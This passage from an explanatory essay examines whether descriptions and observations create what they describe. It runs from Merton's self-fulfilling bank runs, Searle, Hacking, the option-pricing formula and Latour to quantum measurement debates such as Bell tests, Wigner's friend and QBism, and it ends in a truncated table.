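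Merton offered a comparison of this sort for his main subject, race in the United States. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they thought of them as strikebreakers. Shut out of unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work employers offered during strikes. Merton reported that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers. This supports his claim that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, though those industries may have differed in other ways. Showing that the belief caused the exclusion is harder. Biggs raises this doubt about another of Merton's examples, the belief that Black Americans were less intelligent. He suspects that the belief was more an excuse for hatred and fear than the reason white people denied Black Americans good schools.

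Historians have compared the finances of banks that failed with those of banks that survived. In the panic of 1893, American banks that closed and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from banks that never closed, which suggests that runs did hit sound banks. But Biggs finds little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail for good. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 on which Merton based his story, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors beforehand. Large depositors, who knew more about a bank's finances, tended to keep their money in solvent banks.

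Despite these comparisons, expectations may still have contributed to the failures of weak banks. Suppose the simple bank's loans were really worth only $6,000. If everyone waited, the depositors would recover $9,000 in total, so they would be right to expect a loss. If they all ran and the bank had to sell its loans for 60 percent of their value, they would recover only $6,600. Acting on their accurate expectation would therefore cost them another $2,400.

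## The view that descriptions make what they describe

Depositors' expectations cause a bank run, whereas people's acceptance of banknotes is part of what makes them money. Some philosophers and sociologists think descriptions and shared attitudes make up far more of the world. The cautious ones apply this idea to money, marriage and public office, and the boldest extend it to stars and bacteria.

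### Money and other institutional facts

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle distinguished brute facts, such as the fact that a mountain has snow on it, from institutional facts, such as the fact that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill. Institutional facts rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, paper printed by the right government bureau (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

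Searle imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps strangers out because it is too high to climb. Over the years it crumbles into a line of stones that anyone could step over. The line can still keep strangers out, but only if the tribe and its neighbours accept it as a border.

When people already accept someone's authority, that person can make something true with a single declaration. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, borrows an example from the sociologist Barry Barnes: if an absolute monarch designates Robin Hood an outlaw, then Robin is an outlaw, and the king cannot be mistaken about it as he could if he were reporting an existing fact.

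Searle's rules usually apply to types of thing rather than to single items, so everyone can be wrong about a particular note as long as they go on accepting the general rule. A dollar bill that slips behind the printing press is money even if nobody ever sees it, and a perfect forgery is not money even if every shopkeeper who handles it thinks it is real.

The philosopher Amie Thomasson objected that many social facts need no such acceptance. A country can be in recession before anyone has the idea of a recession, and economists can discover the recession later. Descriptions therefore make only some social facts. Searle came to treat recessions as by-products of the facts people do accept, such as who owns what and who owes money to whom.

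The claim does seem right for money and borders. But Searle insisted that something has to be there to count as a border. A row of stones that marked a tribe's border would still be lying there if the tribe died out.

### How a diagnosis can change its patients

Patients, unlike stones, can learn what others call them. Ian Hacking's best-known example of a looping effect is multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seem to have several selves that take turns in control. Doctors described such cases in the nineteenth century but had largely forgotten the diagnosis by the middle of the twentieth.

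Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality again. *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman with sixteen personalities, became a bestseller and then a television film. Unhappy people now had a new account of what might be wrong with them, and more of them came to clinics with the symptoms it described. According to Hacking, these patients had two or three personalities at first, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists came to expect a large number and encouraged patients to bring out more. They also came to believe that forgotten childhood abuse was the cause, and patients began to report recovering memories of abuse.

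The patients' behaviour then changed the classification. The American Psychiatric Association put multiple personality in its diagnostic manual in 1980. In 1994 the association renamed it dissociative identity disorder and, in the new description, emphasised a patient's failure to hold one identity together more than the number of selves.

Hacking thought it contentious to conclude from this history that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. He preferred to say that in 1955 being a multiple was not a way to be a person. People did not experience themselves, or deal with their families and employers, in this way. He reasoned that people can do something on purpose only if they have a description of it. A woman who has never heard of multiple personality may be deeply confused about who she is, but she cannot set out to live as a multiple.

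Another possible explanation is that doctors had been missing the condition and got better at spotting it. Some psychiatrists think that severe trauma produces it in any period. Better detection could explain why the number of patients rose. It explains less easily why each patient had more personalities, though a therapist who asks more questions might also find more. We cannot tell from history alone how much the label contributed, because there is no comparable group of patients who never encountered the diagnosis. There is a good historical case that the label shaped the form the patients' distress took, but a much weaker one that it caused the distress.

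In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking used such cases to distinguish two sorts of category, which philosophers call kinds. Members of an *interactive kind* can become aware of how people classify them and change as a result, while members of an *indifferent kind*, such as quarks, cannot. People can do a great deal to plutonium once they know what it is, but the classification itself does not change the plutonium. Hacking allowed that one condition could be both interactive and indifferent. If autism has a cause in the brain, naming it does not change that cause, but autistic children and their families may respond to the name in many ways.

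Muhammad Ali Khalidi objected in *Interactive Kinds* (2010) that things other than people also change because of how we classify them, and that our classifications then change in response. In dog breeding, for example, a kennel club describes the ideal terrier, breeders choose the puppies that come closest, and later generations look different from the dogs the club first described. The club may then revise its description, and none of this requires the terriers to know how they are classified.

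Khalidi is right that a loop doesn't require awareness. Hacking can still say that awareness makes a distinctive kind of loop possible, because a patient, unlike the terrier, which changes only through breeding, can adopt a label, exaggerate it or campaign against it. These responses make the results harder to foresee. Lowe notes that Hacking thought there was "no general story" about looping, since the effects vary so much from case to case. Finding out whether a diagnosis has changed its patients therefore requires studying that particular diagnosis.

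### What an option is worth

The most detailed case of a theory changing its subject comes from finance. A *call option* is a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a set price by a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who wrote about the bank run, published a way to calculate what an option is worth.

Their central idea is that one can copy an option using shares and borrowed money. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow, and ignore interest. An option to buy it tomorrow for $100 will pay either $20 or nothing. Someone who buys two-thirds of a share for $66.67, using $60 of borrowed money, will get the same payoff. If the share rises, her holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after she repays the loan. If it falls, her holding is worth $60, which leaves nothing. The copy cost her $6.67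 of her own money, so the option should cost $6.67 too. If it sold for $10, she could sell the option, buy the copy and keep $3.33 without risk. Trading that exploits such price gaps is called *arbitrage*.

She needed to know how far the share might move, but not how likely it was to rise. If tomorrow's price were going to be $130 or $80, the same reasoning would give a price of $12.

The Black-Scholes-Merton formula extends this to a share whose price moves all the time. It gives the cost of copying the option with a constantly adjusted holding of shares and a loan. That cost depends on the share's price, the price set in the contract, the time left, the interest rate and the share's *volatility*, or how much its price tends to swing. Anyone can look up the first four, but volatility has to be estimated.

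### How traders came to use the formula

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the year the formula appeared. According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), the formula did not fit the market well at first. Black and Scholes had found only a rough match in New York's small options market, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices in Chicago were further from the formula's values.

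Black started selling sheets of calculated prices to traders. A trader could use a sheet to find two options on the same share, one overpriced and one underpriced, then sell the first and buy the second. If many traders did this, they would push the first price down and the second up. By the second half of the 1970s, the remaining gaps between market prices and calculated prices were too small to matter economically. The formula also passed its main statistical test, which uses the formula to work out the volatility implied by each option's price. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility.

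Trading conditions also moved closer to what the theory assumed. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading costs nothing and that people can borrow freely to buy shares, but in 1973 commissions were high and the Federal Reserve banned investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Options also had a bad reputation, and several American states had once outlawed them. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, recalled that the formula made options look like efficient pricing, and that he "never heard the word 'gambling' again". The theory also helped make its assumption about borrowing true for the exchange's professional traders, because regulators later let them buy shares entirely with borrowed money if their holdings stayed close to what the theory recommended.

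When the American stock market crashed on 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 index of large companies lost about 20 percent and futures contracts on the index fell 29 percent. Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein calculated that if share prices moved as the formula assumes, the chance of such a fall in the futures was one in 10¹⁶⁰. Option prices have fitted the formula less well ever since. Traders now charge more than the formula's price for protection against a steep fall, a pattern they call the *volatility skew*. MacKenzie thinks the skew is too large to be only a correction for the formula's mistake about share prices. He tentatively suggests that it also protects the market against another collapse.

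### Whether the formula was simply right

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that the option-pricing formula succeeded because markets changed to suit its assumptions and traders used it for arbitrage, not because it described a pattern already present in prices. They reject the explanation that the formula was correct all along and traders gradually learned it. MacKenzie adds that if traders had merely been learning the correct formula, its fit with prices should not have worsened after 1987.

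That reply shows that the formula was not always correct, but not how much of the earlier improvement came from traders using it. Mixon (2009) concludes that the formula refined pricing and hedging methods that option traders already used, and that the new exchanges were the direct cause of the boom in trading. Commissions also fell for other reasons, including better technology, and cheaper trading would have narrowed some gaps anyway.

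Not just any formula could have become accurate through use. MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high as the right ones, and that everyone had used them. In the simple example, the option would sell for $13.33. Anyone could sell it at that price, copy it for $6.67 and keep the difference, and people would keep doing this until the price fell. Traders' use of the formula changed prices, but the cost of copying an option limited which prices could last.

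The formula also had no such effect on share prices. It describes them as moving in small random steps, but shares could lose a fifth of their value in a day even when thousands of traders relied on it. A realist can accept this whole account, since it treats traders' use of the formula as one more cause of prices.

### Grades of performativity

MacKenzie sorted such effects into grades. In *generic* performativity, people outside universities use some part of economics. In *effective* performativity, that use affects the economy. In *Barnesian* performativity, named after Barry Barnes, using a theory makes the economy more like the theory's description of it, as happened with option prices in the 1970s. In *counterperformativity*, using a theory makes the economy less like that description.

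Seeing people use a theory is not enough to show that the use made a difference. Some critics think auctions of radio frequencies would have turned out much the same without their celebrated use of game theory. In *MacKenzie's Engine*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) raises a different worry, that the standard for saying people "perform" a market may be too easy to meet. Markets, unlike Halley's Comet, exist only because people keep them going, so the claim that people perform them is trivially true, and only its stronger grades are surprising.

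One advantage of MacKenzie's grades over the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy is that they apply even when nobody believes the theory. A trader may follow a price sheet because her firm tells her to, or use a computer program without knowing its formula. Harel's definition, which requires people to react to a belief in the prediction, would exclude her case. Machine learning researchers study a related idea, performative prediction, in which a model's forecasts change the data they are meant to predict.

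Barnesian performativity may also affect people's characters. Economists often assume that people look after their own interests. In the shared fund experiments described earlier, which Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in 1981, the low contributors were graduate students of economics. Perhaps learning the theory made them more selfish. But Lowe points out that other studies suggest selfish people are more likely to choose economics, so the students may have been selfish before they learned the theory.

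*Portfolio insurance*, a strategy that grew out of option theory and was popular before the 1987 crash, may be a case of counterperformativity. Investors who used it tried to limit their losses by selling shares as prices fell. The theory assumes that one investor's trades do not move the market, but when many large investors sold at once, their selling may have pushed prices down further. Economists disagree about how much this contributed to the crash. Counterperformativity can also be deliberate. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes people using the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's models, which allow for wild swings in prices, to try to create a market unlike the one in the models.

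### Whether this is more than ordinary causation

The word "performative" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for remarks that do something rather than report something. Someone who says "I promise to pay you on Friday" thereby makes a promise. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that publishing an economic model does not work this way. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances constitutes promising rather than causing it. The formula that Black and Scholes published affected option prices only through a chain of ordinary causes, as people read it, calculated with it and traded.

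Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from the further effects of saying it. If a man says "I'll shoot you", his words are a threat. They may also alarm the listener, but that effect might not follow. Mäki thinks the formula's influence on prices is like the alarm. He adds that engineers use physics to build bridges, and hardly anyone would say that physics "performs" the bridge.

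He accepts that some links in the chain of causes are constitutive. Each time a trader on the floor in Chicago said "done," she made a contract by saying it. But the formula only helped cause her to offer the price she did.

Guala (2016) replies that the two cases are closer than Mäki thinks. He argues that a wedding ceremony works mainly by coordinating people's beliefs, so that everyone then expects everyone else to treat the couple as married. If MacKenzie's history is right, the option formula coordinated traders' beliefs in the same way. Peled (2020), in *Restoring constitution*, also tries to save a constitutive reading, using the philosopher Brian Epstein's account of what makes up a social group.

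Guala may well be right about how weddings and formulas both influence people, but Mäki's distinction still holds. Nobody would be married if everyone stopped recognising marriages, but options would still have prices tomorrow if every trader forgot the formula tonight. Those prices might be much the same if traders found another way to work out the cost of copying an option. The formula's effect on the market is therefore a case of causal dependence, which makes it no less important but puts it with the wheat forecast rather than the banknote.

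### Making worlds

Nelson Goodman went much further in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), arguing that we make worlds by making descriptions, or "versions", of them. We can truly say that the sun moves if we take the Earth as fixed, or that it does not move if we take the sun as fixed. Goodman thought the question of how things are apart from every such choice had no answer. His argument concerned descriptions in general, whereas the physicist John Wheeler appealed to quantum measurement when he called the universe participatory.

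Constellations are Goodman's most persuasive example. The seven stars of the Big Dipper belong together only because people on Earth group them. Goodman said the same of the stars themselves, because somebody has to draw a boundary around some glowing gas and count what is inside it as one object that lasts through time. His critic Israel Scheffler answered that people made the word "star", but that stars existed long before people did. Goodman replied that the timeline that puts stars first is also part of a version of the world that we made. He still held that versions can be wrong, and that making a world that fits a right version is hard work.

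Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) points out a gap in this reasoning. Which descriptions people use depends on their interests, so a society with no interest in the sky might have no word for stars. But it does not follow that the facts depend on the descriptions. Goodman's examples mostly show that we make descriptions, not that we make what they describe.

Boghossian also asks what the descriptions work on. If concepts cut up the world as a cutter cuts biscuits from dough, there must be some dough that the cutter did not make. Searle makes the same point about the stones. Another difficulty is that two societies might make incompatible facts. If one made it a fact that the Earth is older than humanity, and another made it a fact that it is not, both would be true, which is impossible. Goodman could reply that each fact holds only in its own world. But his best example does not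 need separate worlds, because it is a fact about one solar system that the sun moves relative to the Earth and stays still relative to itself.

### Facts in a laboratory

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar reached a similar view by watching scientists. Latour spent two years in the 1970s in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute, which had helped to identify TRF, a hormone in the brain that acts on the pituitary gland. *Laboratory Life* (1979), which he wrote with Woolgar, traces how a claim becomes a fact. The claim begins as somebody's guess, then appears in papers with qualifications such as "Smith reports that". Eventually it loses the qualifications and is stated in textbooks, or is assumed without being stated. Scientists then say that everyone came to accept the claim because the substance was there all along. Latour and Woolgar reversed this explanation, holding that the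 substance became real for scientists only when the dispute ended.

Their account of the work is valuable because data seldom arrive ready for use, in finance as elsewhere. When Rubinstein tested option formulas, he found ten contracts for the same Polaroid option trading at three prices, from $3.25 to $3.50, while the share apparently stayed at $37.50. He used weighted averages and excluded the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day's trading because he thought prices then were artificial. These choices helped produce the figures he compared with the formula, but they did not change what the traders had already paid.

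The same distinction applies to TRF. Latour and Woolgar were right that while scientists still disagree about a substance, none of them can win the argument just by saying that her view matches reality. But chemists can now make TRF from its formula, and it acts on the pituitary glands of animals that know nothing about Guillemin's research. The end of a dispute among scientists could hardly explain this effect.

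Latour later gave the boldest version of the view, using Ramses II as his example. The pharaoh's mummy went to Paris for treatment in 1976, and Latour wrote in 1998 that scientists there had concluded that Ramses died of tuberculosis. He asked how the tuberculosis bacillus could have killed Ramses more than 3,000 years before Robert Koch discovered it in 1882. He thought the claim as anachronistic as saying that a machine gun had killed Ramses. In a later essay, he suggested that the diagnosis also changed the past, so that it has been true only since 1976 that Ramses died of tuberculosis.

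The comparison with the machine gun fails because machine guns could not kill anyone until somebody built one, while the bacillus could kill without anyone making it. If bacteria were destroying the pharaoh's lungs, Koch's work played no part in it. The later suggestion is worse, since it implies that examiners in Paris caused a death that had happened in Egypt thousands of years earlier.

Nobody in ancient Egypt could have lived as a tuberculosis patient in the modern sense, with a diagnosis, a bed in a sanatorium and neighbours who had read about germs. That way of being ill did depend on Koch's discovery, much as Hacking thought that living as someone with multiple personality depended on psychiatrists.

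## Whether measuring a physical system creates the result

Quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use for atoms, electrons and light, offers better evidence than Goodman's stars or Latour's bacillus for the view that observers help make every fact. On many readings of the theory, some quantities have no value until a measurement gives them one.

### Three filters

Polarising filters, like the lenses of some sunglasses, give a simple example. Light vibrates at right angles to its path, and the direction of the vibration is its polarisation. Light from a lamp is a mixture of all these directions. A vertical filter lets half of it through, now vertically polarised, and a horizontal filter behind the first blocks all of that light. But adding a third filter between them at 45 degrees lets some light through again.

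When polarised light meets a filter at an angle θ to its polarisation, the fraction that passes is cos²θ. All of the light passes at 0 degrees, half at 45 and none at 90. Half of the lamp's light passes the first filter, half of that passes the middle one, and half of what remains passes the last, so one eighth of the lamp's light gets through all three.

Ordinary wave theory explains this well for a bright beam. But light arrives in single photons, and each photon either passes a filter or does not. The probability that it passes is cos²θ.

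The middle filter must change the photons, because adding a filter could never let more through if filters only sorted photons by a property they already had, as a sieve sorts gravel. A vertical photon that gets through the middle filter comes out polarised at 45 degrees, so it has an even chance of passing the horizontal filter. Physicists say its *state* has changed, meaning the description that gives the probabilities of later results. Measuring does not always change the state, since a vertical photon always passes a vertical filter and comes out unchanged.

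The filters do not show that measurement creates the result, because a hidden property of each photon might already determine whether it gets through the middle filter. The filter would then change the polarisation of the photons that pass, but it would not create the fact that they pass.

### Disturbance and uncertainty

People often run together three claims about quantum measurement:

- Measuring a system disturbs it.
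- Some pairs of quantities, such as position and momentum, never both have sharp values. This is the uncertainty principle.
- There is no result until somebody or something makes the measurement.

Werner Heisenberg connected disturbance with uncertainty in 1927. He imagined finding an electron's position by bouncing light off it. Light of a shorter wavelength locates the electron more exactly but disturbs its momentum more. This makes it sound as if uncertainty were only a flaw in the measurement, and the electron had an exact momentum until the light disturbed it.

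The uncertainty principle in modern textbooks doesn't mention any disturbance. It says that for quantities A and B in any given state,

spread of A × spread of B ≥ a bound set by the state

To test it, a physicist can prepare many particles in the same way, then measure property A on half of them and property B on the other half. No particle undergoes both measurements, so measuring A cannot have disturbed B.

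Heisenberg's version would replace the two spreads with the error in measuring A and the disturbance this causes to B. Masanao Ozawa showed in 2003 that this version is false in general, and proved a longer one:

error × disturbance + error × spread of B + disturbance × spread of A ≥ the same bound

Rozema, Darabi and colleagues (2012) tested both relations on photons in *Violation of Heisenberg's Measurement-Disturbance Relationship by Weak Measurements*. A was whether a photon was polarised horizontally or vertically, and B was which of the two diagonals it was polarised along, each scored as +1 or −1. In the state they chose, both spreads are 1 and so is the bound. A perfect measurement of A has no error, and the disturbance to B can be at most √2, or about 1.41. Error times disturbance is then 0, below the bound, while Ozawa's sum is about 1.41, above it.

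It was hard to find out how much B had changed, because measuring it beforehand would disturb it too. The team used a method that Lund and Wiseman (2010) had proposed in *Measuring measurement–disturbance relationships with weak values*. Each photon first interacts very slightly with a probe, which disturbs it little but also reveals little, so the experimenters average over many photons. The probe and flaws in the equipment lowered the bound to about 0.80. Error times disturbance fell below that at every setting they tried, while Ozawa's sum stayed above it. Inoue and Ozawa (2020) found in *Violation of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation by Stern-Gerlach measurements* that even data from a 1922 experiment on silver atoms violate Heisenberg's version.

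These results depend on how one defines disturbance. In 2013 Paul Busch, Pekka Lahti and Reinhard Werner proved a relation like Heisenberg's, using definitions that describe how a device performs across all states instead of what it does to one. Either way, the textbook uncertainty principle holds even when nothing has disturbed the particles. It limits only how small the spread of results can be, so it does not prove that a photon lacks hidden values.

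### Bell tests

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test for hidden values using pairs of *entangled* particles, whose measurement results are linked even when the particles are far apart. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive one particle of a pair. Each can make either of two measurements, and every result is +1 or −1. If their results are linked, the natural explanation is that the particles left their source with matching instructions.

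Call Alice's two instructed results *a*₀ and *a*₁, and Bob's *b*₀ and *b*₁. Now consider

S = *a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₀*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₀ − *a*₁*b*₁ = *a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) + *a*₁(*b*₀ − *b*₁)

Bob's two numbers are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. S is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average cannot be more than 2. Alice and Bob can measure only one product for each pair, but if they choose their measurements at random, they can estimate the average of each product. For suitable measurements, quantum mechanics predicts that the average of S will be 2√2, or about 2.83.

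*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) names two assumptions behind the limit of 2. *Locality* means that each result depends only on the measurement made at that location and on whatever the particles carry from their common past. *Freedom of choice* means that the choice of measurement is statistically independent of what the particles carry. The limit holds even if what the particles carry fixes only the probabilities of the results.

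Early experiments exceeded the limit but left loopholes. Detectors missed many particles, for example, and the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. In 2015 a Dutch team closed the main loopholes with electrons in two diamonds. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) gives the distance between the diamonds as 1.3 kilometres. Light takes about four millionths of a second to travel that far, and the team finished each pair of measurements before a signal from one side could reach the other. In 245 trials they found an S of 2.42, give or take 0.20. Within three months, two other groups found similar violations with photons.

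No experiment can show that the choices of measurement were truly free. According to *superdeterminism*, something in the distant past correlates these choices with the particles, so that experimenters always happen to choose measurements that give misleading results. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) notes that physicists usually reject this because it would undermine scientific inference in general. A drug trial would prove nothing if the coin tosses that assigned patients to the drug always matched who was going to recover. This is a good reason to set superdeterminism aside, but it is not experimental evidence against it.

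Bell tests alone do not show that measuring a particle creates the result. Popular accounts often say that the tests refute "local realism", which suggests that one can keep locality by denying that particles have properties before anyone measures them. Del Santo and Gisin warn that the phrase is misleading, because Bell's proof has no clear, separate assumption of realism to give up. Even particles that carried only local probabilities, with no fixed results, could not produce the correlations that the tests find.

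### Wigner's friend

Bell tests rely on the assumption that once Alice sees a result, it is a fact for everyone. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory. She sees one definite result. But if Wigner applies quantum mechanics to the whole laboratory, he gets a *superposition*, a combined state that includes both results without singling out either. In principle he could check this by measuring the laboratory as a whole. A superposition would give the same answer every time, while a laboratory with one definite result would give that answer only half the time.

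Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, turned the story into a theorem. Two friends, Charlie and Debbie, sit in separate sealed laboratories and each measure one particle of an entangled pair. Outside, Alice chooses one of three things to do to Charlie's laboratory. She can open the door and ask what he saw, or she can reverse his measurement, which also erases his memory of it, and then measure the particle in one of two other ways. Bob does the same with Debbie's. The theorem starts from three assumptions, which together make up *local friendliness*:

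- What an observer sees is a single real event, and not relative to anyone.
- Alice's and Bob's choices are uncorrelated with anything that happened earlier.
- A choice in one place does not change the probability of a result in a distant place.

If all three are true, a certain combination of Alice's and Bob's average results cannot exceed 6. According to Del Santo and Gisin, quantum mechanics allows it to reach about 7.3.

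These assumptions are weaker than Bell's. They require only that Charlie really did see his result, even when Alice later erased it, and not that the particles' common past accounts for the link between distant results. Many physicists accept the findings of Bell experiments by saying that distant results are linked even though the choice of measurement on one side doesn't affect the other. Bong and colleagues point out that this would not be enough if real observers broke the new limit, because anyone who kept the other two assumptions would have to deny that Charlie's result was a fact for everyone.

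In their experiment, each friend was the path of a photon. An optical component sent horizontally polarised photons one way and vertically polarised photons another, so the path recorded the polarisation. To learn a friend's result, the experimenters inserted a mirror that revealed the path. To reverse the friend's measurement, they let the two paths rejoin. They recorded about 91,000 photon pairs for each of the nine combinations of choices and varied how much noise they mixed with the entangled light. When the entangled part was 80 percent of the mixture, the results exceeded one of Bell's limits but none of the local friendliness limits. With a purer mixture, they exceeded limits of both kinds.

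Few people would call a photon's path an observer, and the experiment also left open loopholes of the kind the 2015 Bell tests closed. But someone who keeps all three assumptions must still say what counts as an observer. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, tested slightly more capable friends on an IBM quantum computer. The simplest friend stored a result and used it to flip a switch. The most elaborate used its stored result to decide how much to bet on the next one, following a rule the researchers fixed in advance. On a scale where local friendliness allows at most 0 and quantum mechanics at most 0.83, the simple friend scored 0.47 and the betting friend 0.31.

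The lower score may be due only to the extra noise of a longer program. Alice's and Bob's parts also ran on the same chip, whereas a strict test would require them to be about 1.8 kilometres apart. A friend with two bits of memory is still far simpler than Charlie. Other physicists have proposed using a human-level AI on a quantum computer, which Del Santo and Gisin regard as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

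*Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios* (2025) shows that nobody outside can break the limits if the friend's measurement spreads copies of the result into the surroundings. Light and air spread such copies in any normal room, so the test would fail in an ordinary laboratory. The photon paths and the small programs could break the limits because the experimenters could undo every trace of the record.

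### Why a detector is enough

In standard accounts, a measurement requires only a physical record, and no person has to look at it. Electrons sent through two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen, as waves would. If a detector records which slit each electron went through, the stripes disappear, even if nobody ever reads the detector.

Mathematically, the stripes come from a term in the probabilities that combines the two routes. A detector multiplies this term by a number that measures how similar its state after an electron uses the left slit is to its state after an electron uses the right. The number is 1 if the two states are the same, which leaves the stripes unaffected, and 0 if they are completely different, which removes the stripes. A speck of dust that the electron knocked aside could also act as a detector. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025)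 uses a camera as the measuring device in the well-known story of a cat whose life depends on a random quantum event.

Wigner suspected that consciousness made the difference, and the detector alone does not prove him wrong. It explains why the stripes vanish, but not why people then find one result instead of a superposition of two. Physicists still disagree about this *measurement problem*. Adding a mind does not explain the single result unless someone can say how a mind picks it out, and nothing in the experiments requires a mind.

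The detector affects what it measures, much as a cold thermometer cools a cup of tea, but a physicist's expectations do not. Being sure that the next photon will pass a 45-degree filter does not make it more likely to pass. She can choose the filter's angle, and therefore which polarization to test for, but she cannot choose whether the photon passes.

### Wheeler's participatory universe

The American physicist John Wheeler thought that observers do much to make a fact by choosing which question to ask. He illustrated this with a game of Twenty Questions. While he was out of the room, the other guests agreed not to choose a word. Each could answer yes or no freely, as long as he had in mind a word that fitted all the answers so far. Wheeler's questions gradually narrowed the possibilities until he asked whether the word was "cloud", and they said yes. Different questions would have led to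 a different word, but he could not have picked the word himself.

Wheeler also applied the idea to the past. Light from a distant quasar can reach the Earth around both sides of a galaxy in between. An astronomer can measure which side each photon came by, or combine the two beams and get a pattern that seems to require both routes. She can make this choice billions of years after the light passed the galaxy. Wheeler concluded that the photon had no definite route until a device registered it, and called the universe "participatory".

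The best support for his view is an argument by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, which Asher Peres and David Mermin later simplified. The simplified version uses nine quantities for a pair of particles, arranged in a square of three rows and three columns. Each quantity gives +1 or −1 when measured, and the three in any row or column can be measured together. Quantum mechanics predicts that the three results will multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the last column. If each quantity already had a fixed value, the product of all nine would be +1 when calculated by rows and −1 when calculated by columns, which is impossible. So a measurement cannot simply reveal a value that existed regardless of what else was measured with it.

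For at least some quantities, this rules out the surveyor's picture of measurement, in which a hill's height does not depend on what else he measures that day, but it does not rule out every hidden cause of the result. The quasar example is even weaker evidence that measurement creates the result. A physicist can say that the light spread along both routes and that the astronomer's equipment determined only what happened when it arrived, so nothing about the past depended on her measurement.

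Wheeler thought that a grain of photographic emulsion could register a photon, so consciousness was not needed. That made his view easier to defend but took away much of the observer's special role, because if grains of emulsion register photons, most of the registering in the universe happens with no inquirer present.

### QBism

The main idea of QBism (originally short for "quantum Bayesianism") is that a quantum state is a person's set of credences about what she will experience if she acts on the world in various ways. The theory's rule for probabilities is a guide to making those credences consistent with one another. *Quantum Measurement and the Paulian Idea* (Fuchs and Schack, 2014) describes a measurement as creating something new, the experience she has when she acts.

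QBism makes Wigner's friend much less puzzling. The friend has had an experience and changes her credences. Wigner hasn't had that experience, so he keeps his, and neither is wrong. QBism also doesn't require one particle to affect another at a distance. When Alice sees her result, she changes what she expects to hear from Bob, but nothing changes at Bob's location. QBism's strongest attraction is that both answers follow from treating quantum states as an agent's credences.

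A drawback of QBism is that a result belongs to the person who has it. Critics say this turns physics into a tool for predicting one's own experiences, with no account of the world that produces them. Christopher Fuchs rejects the charge in *On Participatory Realism* (2016), where he says reality is more than any description from the outside can capture. *The Limit and Its Ground* (2026) questions whether QBism justifies that claim, because it is unclear how a rule about what people ought to expect could support realism about anything. QBists themselves call their picture of the world unfinished. *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) suggests that the world may consist of countless small acts of creation, and that those involving observers are only a special case. If so, inquiry would account for very little of the creation, which is the same difficulty Wheeler faces.

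QBism does not make results depend on what people believe about them. It treats a result as part of someone's experience, so the result cannot exist without that experience. But whether she gives a result a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 beforehand, the outcome may surprise her. Unlike the man on the plank, she cannot improve her chances by being confident.

### Accounts without creation

In *Bohmian mechanics*, which David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have exact positions, and a wave guides them. An electron goes through one slit while its wave goes through both, which produces the stripes. Measuring an electron's position reveals roughly where it already was.

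Other quantities, such as spin, are less simple even in Bohm's theory. A magnet can sort particles into an upper and a lower beam according to their spin, which has two possible results. In the theory, a particle's starting position can determine which beam it joins. If the experimenter reverses the magnet's field, the same particle from the same position may still go up, but going up now counts as the opposite spin. The result was settled beforehand only in combination with the equipment, which is why the argument from the square does not rule out Bohm's theory.

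The theory also needs influences between distant particles. Del Santo and Gisin describe a theorem that rules out hidden influences that travel faster than light but at a finite speed, because people could use them to send messages faster than light. So a Bohmian has to accept influences that act instantly, which are hard to reconcile with relativity.

According to the *many-worlds* interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a measurement has more than one result. A photon that meets a 45-degree filter passes through it in one branch of the universe and fails to pass in another, and a version of the experimenter sees each result. Measuring does not select or create a result, since every possible result occurs, and branches also form when nobody is measuring anything. It is hard to explain what a probability of 0.9 for one result means if both results are certain to happen.

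*Spontaneous collapse* theories change the equations of quantum mechanics so that superpositions occasionally break down by themselves, and very quickly in large objects such as detectors. These theories make different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics, but no experiment has yet found evidence for the change.

*Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers about these views in 2025. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 36 percent preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional view that a particle's properties are not fixed until they are measured. The table lists the main alternatives, and its third column follows Bong and colleagues.

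| Account | What happens in a measurement | Which part of local friendliness it gives up | Share in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | Every possible result occurs, in different branches | Single results that hold for everyone | 15 percent |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particle positions and the equipment determine the result | No influence at a distance | 7 percent |
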